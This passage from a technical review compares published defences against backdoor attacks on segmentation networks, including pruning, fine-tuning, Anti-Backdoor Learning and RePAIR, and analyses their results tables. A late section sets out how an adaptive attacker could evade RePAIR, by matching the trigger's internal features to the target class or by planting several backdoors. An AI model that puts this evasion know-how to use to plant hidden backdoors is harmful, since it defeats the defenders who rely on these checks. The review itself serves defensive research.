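| Object-Free | 60.8 | 0.8 | 45.3 | 37.0 |
| ConSeg | 86.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 | 75.5 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 95.5 | 3.3 | 87.4 | 80.7 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 97.0 | 94.2 | 86.2 | 85.3 |
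| BADSEG, road to car | 96.9 | 96.9 | 94.1 | 94.1 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 96.8 | 37.0 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

On DeepLabV3+, Segment Cleanse almost eliminated four of the eight backdoors but had little or no effect on three others. On SegFormer, it did not reduce any attack by more than 14 points.

These figures measure the combined effect of the search and the retraining, so they are weaker evidence about detection than they seem. A low final ASR doesn't prove that Segment Cleanse found the trigger, because further training on clean images can weaken a backdoor by itself. The search may also have succeeded where the final ASR is high, because the retraining in this test changed only the decoder, the last part of the network, and a backdoor might survive in the earlier layers. The ConSeg result on DeepLabV3+ is easier to interpret. The ASR was 86.23% both before and after, and retraining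 would normally have changed it at least slightly, so the method probably found nothing to repair.

Segment Cleanse may have failed on ConSeg because the trigger, a natural motorcycle, is hard to reconstruct as a small pattern. That can't explain why it removed the car-to-road backdoor but left the car-to-person one almost intact. Both attacks put one small shape at the centre of the car, and the car-to-person shape is the more opaque in BADSEG's optimised settings. Brosch and Maag don't give a reason, but Segment Cleanse may be better at finding patterns that turn objects into background, since Mao and colleagues developed it alongside an attack of that kind.

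They also don't say how often the search reports a trigger in an unpoisoned model. Without that rate, an owner can't tell how strongly a positive result suggests poisoning. A small patch that turns cars into road might exist in some clean models too, because the two classes have similar features.

The test requires a lot of clean data and computation. A thousand clean images is a third of the Cityscapes training set, and an owner who had that many with reliable masks could use them for several other checks. The search allowed up to 100 passes through the images for each candidate target, or 1.8 million image evaluations for 18 targets without early stopping. The eight attacks tested did not include BADSEG's single-car or red-car versions. If only one car in ten is red, even the exact red-car trigger would work on only about a tenth of the cars in the search, and Segment Cleanse might discard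 it as a weak candidate.

### Searching for many kinds of trigger

*DeBackdoor* describes a model test for which the owner needs only a few clean images and the ability to run the model, not access to its parameters. The method searches several families of triggers rather than looking for the smallest patch. These families include patches, faint overlays, colour filters and slight warping of the whole image.

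The search starts with a random trigger from one family and changes a detail, such as a pixel, the shape or the position. It keeps the change if the new trigger works better on the clean images. To avoid settling too soon on a mediocre trigger, it also keeps changes that make the trigger worse, often at first and then less and less. If the final trigger has a high ASR, the model counts as backdoored, even if the weakness is accidental. This definition is reasonable for an owner who has to decide whether to use the model.

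The ordinary ASR is a poor guide for such a search because it can stay the same when the trigger improves slightly, if the model's prediction doesn't change for any image in a small batch. The method therefore uses a smoothed ASR that also responds to small improvements. Segmentation might need less smoothing, since each image contains thousands of victim pixels and a slightly better trigger would probably change the predictions for some of them.

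The search reportedly identified backdoored classifiers almost perfectly. Nobody seems to have tried it on a segmentation model, where the owner would have to decide which pixels should change and to which class. With 19 classes, there are 342 pairs of victim and target class. One run of the model on an image gives results for all classes, but the search would still have to optimize triggers for many pairs separately.

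### What a test for the texture attack would need

None of the detectors above has a published result on the texture attack. Zhang et al. and Brosch and Maag tested only attacks with false labels, and the methods for varied triggers have results only for image classifiers. The colour filters in *DeBackdoor* are perhaps the closest case, but they cover the whole image, while the foliage covers only the surface the attacker wants to disguise.

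Two of the methods, including TRIM, would have trouble detecting the foliage trigger. TRIM looks for a region whose removal changes the model's answer. In a segmentation version, the change would have to occur outside that region, but the foliage changes only the labels of the pixels it covers. Removing it would therefore look like removing any ordinary object.

Trigger reconstruction has a similar problem. Suppose a search looks for a texture that makes the model label the pixels under it "building". It would find one in any good model, poisoned or not, because a good model correctly gives that label to a picture of a roof. A useful search would have to exclude everything that really looks like a building, and the loss function above has no term for that.

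An owner could instead paste photographs of known materials, such as foliage, gravel and plastic sheeting, over open ground in clean satellite images and count how many of the pasted pixels the model labels as building. Running the same images through a model trained on data from another source would give a baseline. With 20 materials and 50 images, this takes 1,000 runs of each model, far fewer than Segment Cleanse might need.

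Pasting has an advantage if a poisoned model responds to the sharp edges or odd colours of pasted foliage rather than to foliage itself, because a pasted test patch may have them too. The main weakness is that the owner has to choose which materials to test. Foliage is an obvious candidate, but a pattern that the attacker designed and printed would not be in the owner's collection.

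## Removing a backdoor or correcting its output

An owner with good evidence of a backdoor can discard the model and train a new one on trusted data. If that costs too much, the owner can try to repair the model or correct its output. In the published tests, further training, pruning and Anti-Backdoor Learning mostly either left the backdoor in place or badly damaged the model. RePAIR, a correction method from October 2026, did much better, but only its developers seem to have tested it so far.

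| Method | What the owner needs | What it changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trusted images with correct masks | the model's parameters |
| Pruning | trusted images, without masks | a few channels, set to zero |
| Anti-Backdoor Learning | the suspect training data and control over training | the model's parameters |
| RePAIR | unlabelled images, probably including some with the trigger | the output for selected pixels |

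### Further training on clean data

Fine-tuning trains the model further on images whose masks the owner trusts. These images don't contain the trigger, so they don't train the model to label a car with a sticker as a car. The backdoor probably fades because the parameters that produce it shift as the model adapts to the new images.

Three teams tested fine-tuning backdoored models for ten passes through a set of clean images 10% the size of the training set. Zhang and colleagues used ConvNeXt-T on BDD100K, Lan and colleagues used DeepLabV3 on Cityscapes, and Brosch and Maag used DeepLabV3+ and SegFormer on Cityscapes. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), in per cent, before and after fine-tuning.

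| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | DeepLabV3 | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BADSEG, car to road | 94.3 → 52.9 | – | 95.5 → 13.4 | 87.4 → 86.5 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 93.5 → 49.0 | – | 97.0 → 81.9 | 86.2 → 85.1 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 98.4 → 58.1 | – | 96.9 → 86.4 | 94.1 → 89.7 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 93.2 → 56.3 | – | 96.8 → 97.7 | 95.5 → 95.1 |
| Object-Free | 78.6 → 31.2 | – | 60.8 → 6.3 | 45.3 → 46.9 |
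| Influencer, random place | – | 93.0 → 7.7 | – | – |
| Influencer, near the victim | – | 95.5 → 55.1 | 88.6 → 56.4 | 26.4 → 26.6 |
| Influencer, scattered labels | – | 96.8 → 29.5 | 97.4 → 12.4 | 28.7 → 35.4 |
| ConSeg | – | – | 86.2 → 84.5 | 89.2 → 93.9 |

Training on smaller clean sets weakened the backdoor less. The car-to-road attack on ConvNeXt-T still had an ASR of 91% after training on 1% of the data, and 62% after training on 5%. But every run lasted ten passes over its clean set, so a set ten times larger also meant about ten times as many parameter updates. Nobody trained longer on the smaller sets to find out whether the extra images or the extra updates lowered the ASR.

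### Why the two 2026 studies disagree

After fine-tuning, the car-to-road attack had an ASR of 53% in one study and 13% in the other. In the study with the lower ASR, fine-tuning also reduced the average clean score across the eight attacks on DeepLabV3+ from 73% to 38%. The best fine-tuned model scored 56%, below the worst poisoned model before fine-tuning (63%).

In a model that inaccurate, the ASR is a poor measure of the backdoor, because a car labelled "building" counts as a success for the defence. Damage to the model can also keep the ASR high. A badly damaged model might label most sidewalks as road even without a trigger, which could explain why the sidewalk attack's ASR stayed at 98%.

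Zhang and colleagues say that a good defence must preserve a model's scores on clean images, but they do not report those scores after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning left half of the backdoor in place, and it may also have lowered the model's accuracy.

Fine-tuning on correctly labelled images from the same dataset shouldn't halve a model's score. The same recipe lowered SegFormer's score by less than three points, so the images probably aren't the cause. A learning rate that was too high for DeepLabV3+ is more likely, but neither study reports the rate it used for fine-tuning. Large updates would damage both the backdoor and the rest of the model, while small ones would leave both intact. That would fit the results for both models, but it is a guess.

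The poison rate was probably 20% in the earlier study and 10% in the later one. This difference is unlikely to explain much, because Lan and colleagues also used 20% and their results resemble those for DeepLabV3+. On both networks, the version with the trigger near the victim kept an ASR of about 55%, while the ASR of the version with scattered labels fell much further.

The network seems to matter more. None of the attacks on SegFormer lost more than five points, and the Influencer attack with scattered labels gained almost seven. The fine-tuning of ConvNeXt-T probably also involved more updates, because a tenth of BDD100K's labelled images could be up to 1,000, while a tenth of the Cityscapes training set is about 300.

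A test that could settle the question would report the attack success rate (ASR) and the clean score after every pass, at several learning rates. It should also report how often the model makes the target error on images without the trigger.

### Pruning

Pruning assumes that a backdoor uses parts of the network that are inactive on ordinary images. The owner runs clean images through the model, ranks the channels of a late layer (the features it computes at every position) by how active they are, and sets the least active ones to zero. The original 2018 method then fine-tunes the model, but the segmentation tests have separate results for pruning.

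Pruning hardly weakened any of the attacks. After Zhang and colleagues removed 10% of the channels, the car-to-road attack had an ASR of 93.4%, compared with 94.3% before. In the tests by Lan and colleagues, the largest drop in ASR was nine points, after they removed 30 of 256 channels. On DeepLabV3+, pruning raised the ASR of seven of the eight attacks, in one case from 61% to 71%. The clean score fell by less than a point.

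Zhang and colleagues suggest that pruning the last layer fails because the trigger's features are spread over many positions and channels. A simpler explanation may be that, to turn a car into road, the backdoor has to produce the features that the model uses for road. These are active in almost every street photograph, so ranking channels by activity would protect them from pruning. Pruning an earlier layer, where the network detects the trigger, might work better, but the tests didn't include this and never removed more than 12% of the channels.

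### Anti-Backdoor Learning

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), published in 2021, uses the suspect training data and needs no trusted replacement. It assumes that a network learns poisoned images faster than ordinary ones, because the trigger makes their labels easy to predict. The owner trains the model for a while and sets aside the images with suspiciously low loss. Training normally lowers the loss, but the owner now adjusts the parameters to increase it on those images, so that the model unlearns the link between trigger and label. Further training on the remaining images can restore lost accuracy.

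The table gives the ASR in per cent after ABL. The clean scores are averages over the four BADSEG attacks for ConvNeXt-T and over all eight attacks for the other two networks.

| Attack | ConvNeXt-T | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BADSEG, car to road | 77.5 | 17.3 | 62.5 |
| BADSEG, car to person | 78.0 | 90.4 | 2.3 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 89.6 | 86.2 | 73.4 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 90.9 | 92.2 | 17.6 |
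| Object-Free | 55.4 | 0.8 | 9.1 |
| Influencer, near the victim | – | 83.9 | 10.9 |
| Influencer, scattered labels | – | 94.6 | 15.1 |
| ConSeg | – | 1.1 | 0.7 |
| Clean score, before → after | 62.8 → 55.3 | 73.3 → 41.0 | 75.8 → 22.5 |

SegFormer had low rates, but its clean score was 22.5%, which makes the model useless. ConvNeXt-T lost less accuracy, but most of the backdoor remained.

The difference in accuracy is probably due to retraining. Brosch and Maag list zero passes for the recovery stage, so they did no further training after the unlearning. Zhang and colleagues describe retraining on the remaining data, which would have restored some of the accuracy and perhaps some of the backdoor, since that data still contained poisoned images.

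ABL also has trouble finding the poisoned images, because their losses were similar to those of clean images in these attacks. Brosch and Maag set aside 1% of the training data, about 30 of the 2,975 Cityscapes images, when about 300 were poisoned. If selecting images by loss were no better than selecting them at random, about 27 of those 30 would be clean, and the model would mostly unlearn correct labels.

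### Car features behind a road label

RePAIR corrects pixel labels after the model has processed an image, without changing the model's parameters. Brosch and Maag base it on the observation that when the trigger makes the final layers label a car as road, features deeper inside the network often still resemble those of a car.

Most training images show cars with correct labels, so the network has to keep computing good features for cars. It can probably fit the poisoned images most easily by leaving those features in place and letting the trigger override them near the output.

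To describe the override, Brosch and Maag treat it as a transfer of probability from the victim class v to the target class t:

q = p + s(e_t − e_v), with 0 ≤ s ≤ p_v

Here p is the list of class probabilities the model would give a pixel without the trigger, and q is the list with the trigger. The vector e_t has a 1 for the target class t and 0 for every other class, and e_v does the same for the victim class v. The trigger moves an amount s of probability from v to t, which shrinks the victim's lead by 2s. The target class becomes more probable than the victim class once s exceeds (p_v − p_t)/2. If the victim class is car, with probability 0.8, and the target class is road, with probability 0.1, this threshold is 0.35.

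| Probability moved | Car | Road | All other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| s = 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| s = 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Putting road ahead of car doesn't always make road the final answer, because a third class may still be ahead of both. If a pixel starts with 0.40 for car, 0.25 for road and 0.35 for truck, moving 0.08 from car to road gives car 0.32 and road 0.33, so the model labels the pixel as truck.

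Moving s back would undo the attack, but the owner sees only q. A pixel with 0.30 for car and 0.60 for road could be an attacked car or a patch of road that is hard to classify. RePAIR uses the model's internal features to tell these cases apart. It doesn't estimate s, so the formula describes the idea behind the method more than its steps.

### Finding the attacked pair without labels

RePAIR needs the model and a pool of unlabelled images. For DeepLabV3+, it takes features from the last stage of the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features before the final layers assign classes. For each class, such as car, it averages the features of all pixels that the model assigns to that class. It then compares each pixel's features with these averages, and the class with the most similar average becomes the pixel's internal class. RePAIR calculates the averages from other images so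 that an image doesn't influence its own result.

It then scores every possible pair of victim and target class:

G(v, t) = share of pixels whose internal class is v and whose output label is t

Some disagreement is normal, especially between similar classes such as sidewalk and road. The attacked pair stands out only if the backdoor adds more disagreement than any other pair has naturally, by a margin large enough to cover sampling error.

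The result therefore depends on what the pool contains. Suppose that cars fill 6% of every image, the trigger appears in 10% of the images, and nearly all attacked pixels keep their car features. Then about 0.6% of the pixels in the pool have car features but are predicted as "road". If ordinary confusion between sidewalk and road affects 0.2% of the pixels, the attacked pair has the higher score. If only 1% of the images contain the trigger, the attacked pair's share drops to 0.06%, and sidewalk and road would be mistaken for the attacked pair.

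Brosch and Maag say that the pool may contain triggered images, but the argument suggests that it usually must contain some. An owner with the poisoned training data already has such images, but one who downloaded a finished model might have none until someone uses the trigger. The paper doesn't test how the result depends on the share of triggered images in the pool.

No single layer of SegFormer was enough to separate the classes, so RePAIR measures how similar a pixel's features are to the victim and target averages in several layers. It combines these similarities with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, and trains the regression on SegFormer's own labels. For SegFormer, RePAIR also identifies the two classes first and then uses several tests to decide which is the victim.

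If no pair stands out clearly, RePAIR leaves the original output unchanged. This does not mean the model is clean. The experiments also don't include an unpoisoned model, so it is unknown how often RePAIR would detect an attack that isn't there and change correct predictions.

### Screening the reference images

Once it has a pair, RePAIR needs examples of normal victim pixels. Its pool may contain poisoned images, and using them would carry the attack into the repair.

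RePAIR first rejects images with unstable internal classes. It then rejects images that have lost most of the evidence for the victim class, and those that have lost a moderate amount and also shifted unusually strongly towards the target class. It never readmits a rejected image, even if few images remain. RePAIR stays inactive unless at least 24 images pass and they cover at least 75% of the classes.

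Brosch and Maag avoid calling the remaining images clean because nobody has checked them. The screen tests for damage to the victim class, so it could miss a triggered image with no cars in it. Such an image probably wouldn't harm the repair of cars, because it contributes no false car pixels.

### Locating and correcting pixels

RePAIR first checks a new image for pixels with victim features but a target label. It adds further tests for pixels whose internal evidence is weak. One of these flags a pixel if the difference q_t − q_v is unusually large compared with its usual value for similar reference pixels.

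RePAIR moves the features of a flagged pixel towards those of similar victim pixels from the reference images, then runs the rest of the network again. The search for similar pixels ignores the direction from victim to target in feature space. Otherwise it would favour pixels that look partly like the target, and the correction is meant to reverse the shift towards the target.

If the pixel still doesn't get the victim label, RePAIR adjusts the two classes' scores before the model converts them to probabilities. Let ℓ_v and ℓ_t be these scores and m the required lead for the victim class. The full correction adds d/2 to the victim's score and subtracts d/2 from the target's, where

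d = max(0, m − (ℓ_v − ℓ_t))

For example, if the score is 1 for car and 4 for road, and the required lead is 0.5, then d is 3.5. The new scores are 2.75 for car and 2.25 for road. RePAIR sometimes applies only part of this correction.

Changing one pixel's features can affect its neighbours, so a final check restores the original label of any unflagged pixel that has changed to the target class. The check doesn't cover pixels that change from the target class to another class, so road pixels next to a repaired car could still be relabelled as car.

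### What the bound promises

Brosch and Maag give an upper limit for the ASR that remains after the repair:

remaining ASR ≤ original ASR × [η + (1 − η)ε] + δ

Here η is the share of successfully attacked pixels that RePAIR fails to flag, ε is the share of flagged ones that keep the target label, and δ covers victim pixels that the repair itself turns into the target class. If the original ASR is 95%, RePAIR misses 2% of the attacked pixels, fails to correct 1% of those it flags and creates no new errors, the limit is

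0.95 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.01) = 0.028, or 2.8%

If RePAIR has found the right pair, η can't exceed the share of attacked pixels that lack internal evidence of the victim class. This connects the limit to the observation about car features. If every attacked pixel lacks that evidence, η could be 1, and the limit is no lower than the original ASR.

The formula mostly sorts the possible failures into groups. It doesn't show that any group is small, and the paper doesn't list measured values for η or ε. The evidence that RePAIR works comes from the experiments.

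### Results on Cityscapes

The attacker poisoned 10% of the training images in each test. The table gives the ASR (%) after RePAIR, and the fine-tuning table gives the starting values.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+ | SegFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer, near the victim | 1.18 | 0.00 |
| Influencer, scattered labels | 1.01 | 0.00 |
| ConSeg | 1.51 | 0.54 |
| Object-Free | 1.10 | 0.00 |
| BADSEG, car to road | 2.35 | 0.00 |
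| BADSEG, car to person | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| BADSEG, road to car | 0.46 | 0.00 |
| BADSEG, sidewalk to road | 7.86 | 0.31 |

No other defence performed nearly as well across all eight attacks. Segment Cleanse did slightly better on three of the attacks on DeepLabV3+ but had no effect on others. Some of the 7.86% for sidewalks may be ordinary error, since sidewalks are easy to mistake for road.

After the repair, the average clean score rose from 73.3% to 74.5% on DeepLabV3+ but fell from 75.8% to 72.3% on SegFormer. Most of the SegFormer models probably lost more than this 3.5-point average, because one attack had already lowered the average before the repair. The lowest of the eight SegFormer clean scores was 48.3% before the repair and 53.1% after it. If both scores belong to the same attack, the other seven models lost 4.7 points on average.

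A 3.5-point drop in an average over 19 classes is a total loss of about 66 points across those classes. RePAIR mainly changes pixels between two classes, so one or both may have lost a large part of their scores, or the changed features may have spoiled the labels of other classes nearby. The paper gives no scores for individual classes, so an owner can't tell which happened. The difference matters because labeling clean road as cars could be as dangerous as the attack.

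The zeros on SegFormer also hint at overcorrection, because even clean models make some of these mistakes. An unpoisoned DeepLabV3 labelled 0.13% of car pixels as road in the tests by Lan and colleagues, and a good model would normally mistake more than 0.31% of sidewalk pixels for road. RePAIR seems to have changed ordinary mistakes as well as attacked pixels. This helps when a pixel really belongs to the victim class, but the same tendency would relabel some genuine target pixels as the victim class.

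Neither main score measures how many victim pixels regain the correct label, "car". The ASR doesn't depend on which label replaces "road", and the score on triggered images excludes the victim pixels, although Brosch and Maag cite it as part of the evidence for recovery. Most victim pixels probably return to "car", because the correction pushes pixels towards the victim class. Reporting the share of victim pixels with the correct label would show whether they do.

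### Weaker results on PASCAL VOC

PASCAL VOC images usually show one or a few objects, and everything else belongs to a single background class. The attacks aimed to make the model label people as background.

| Attack | DeepLabV3+, before → after | SegFormer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Influencer, near the victim | 12.2 → 5.4 | 4.8 → 0.1 |
| Influencer, scattered labels | 15.0 → 5.5 | 7.3 → 0.2 |
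| ConSeg | 16.1 → 7.1 | 6.7 → 0.2 |
| Object-Free | 99.7 → 8.5 | 98.4 → 0.5 |
| BADSEG, object to background | 92.1 → 19.7 | 95.8 → 0.3 |

Only the last two attacks worked well enough to test a defence. On DeepLabV3+, RePAIR left almost a fifth of the person pixels as background after the BADSEG attack. (The paper's text attributes the 99.7% to ConSeg, but its table gives it to the Object-Free attack.)

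Brosch and Maag blame the background class, which covers surfaces as varied as grass and furniture, so an average over them describes none of them well. Ordinary confusion between people and background can also resemble the attack.

It is unknown how much the repair reduces accuracy on clean images, because the paper doesn't report clean scores without the defence. After the repair, the average clean scores were 58.2% for DeepLabV3+ and 76.2% for SegFormer. Lan and colleagues had clean scores of about 75% with the older DeepLabV3, but they trained on seven times as many images, so their result is a poor baseline.

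Brosch and Maag didn't apply RePAIR to ADE20K models, where the attacks reached an ASR of only 2% to 5%. The original black-line attack was more effective on ADE20K, turning about 80% of person pixels into palm tree, but it used a different class pair and almost twice the poison rate.

### An attacker who knows about RePAIR

The paper and its appendix contain no test against an attacker who adapts to the defence. Such a test matters because RePAIR's code is public and its main assumption is easy to identify.

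An attacker who supplies the finished model could train it to give cars with the trigger the same internal features as road. RePAIR would then find no contradiction between the features and the output. An attacker who can only poison the data has less control over the features, but could use a substitute model to search for triggers that have this effect.

An attacker could also plant several backdoors. RePAIR selects one pair of classes. If a model turns cars into road and people into vegetation, RePAIR might stay inactive because neither pair clearly stands out, or it might repair the cars and leave the people missing.

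The Object-Free attack raises a similar problem without adaptation, because the attacker can choose the victim class after training. The Cityscapes test measured only cars segmented as road, so it doesn't show what happens when the attacker later puts the patch on a cyclist. RePAIR also has no results for BADSEG's single-car and red-car attacks, which produce fewer contradictory pixels per image and would make the pair harder to find.

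### Why a texture attack might leave nothing to recover

Nobody has tested RePAIR, or any other repair method described here, on the satellite texture attack, so the following is an inference from how the two methods work.

When a trigger makes the network miss a car, most of the car is still visible in the image, so the network probably still computes car features for it. If foliage covers a road, the network might infer the road from the surroundings, but the covered pixels contain no evidence of asphalt for RePAIR to restore.

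The network might still compute foliage features for a patch it labels "building". RePAIR could then identify foliage as the victim class and relabel the patch as foliage. That would remove the phantom building but wouldn't bring back the road.

Even that evidence could be missing in the texture attack. In a dirty-label attack, most cars in the training data are labelled correctly, which pushes the network to keep its car features. But the foliage inserted in the texture attack is always labelled "building". If the network can distinguish it from real trees by its edges or colours, training doesn't push it to compute foliage features for the inserted patches. Their features could move towards building at an early layer. The internal class would then agree with the output, and η in the formula for the remaining ASR would be close to 1.

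Fine-tuning on clean satellite images could fail for a related reason. These images show real trees labelled as foliage, which the poisoned models already segment well. If the backdoor depends on traces of the editing, which clean images lack, fine-tuning may not remove it.

Someone with a poisoned satellite model could check this without building the full defence. They would paste the foliage over roads and lawns, calculate the internal class of each covered pixel, and count how many are classed as building, foliage or the original surface. Repeating the count for several layers would show whether and where the evidence disappears in the network.
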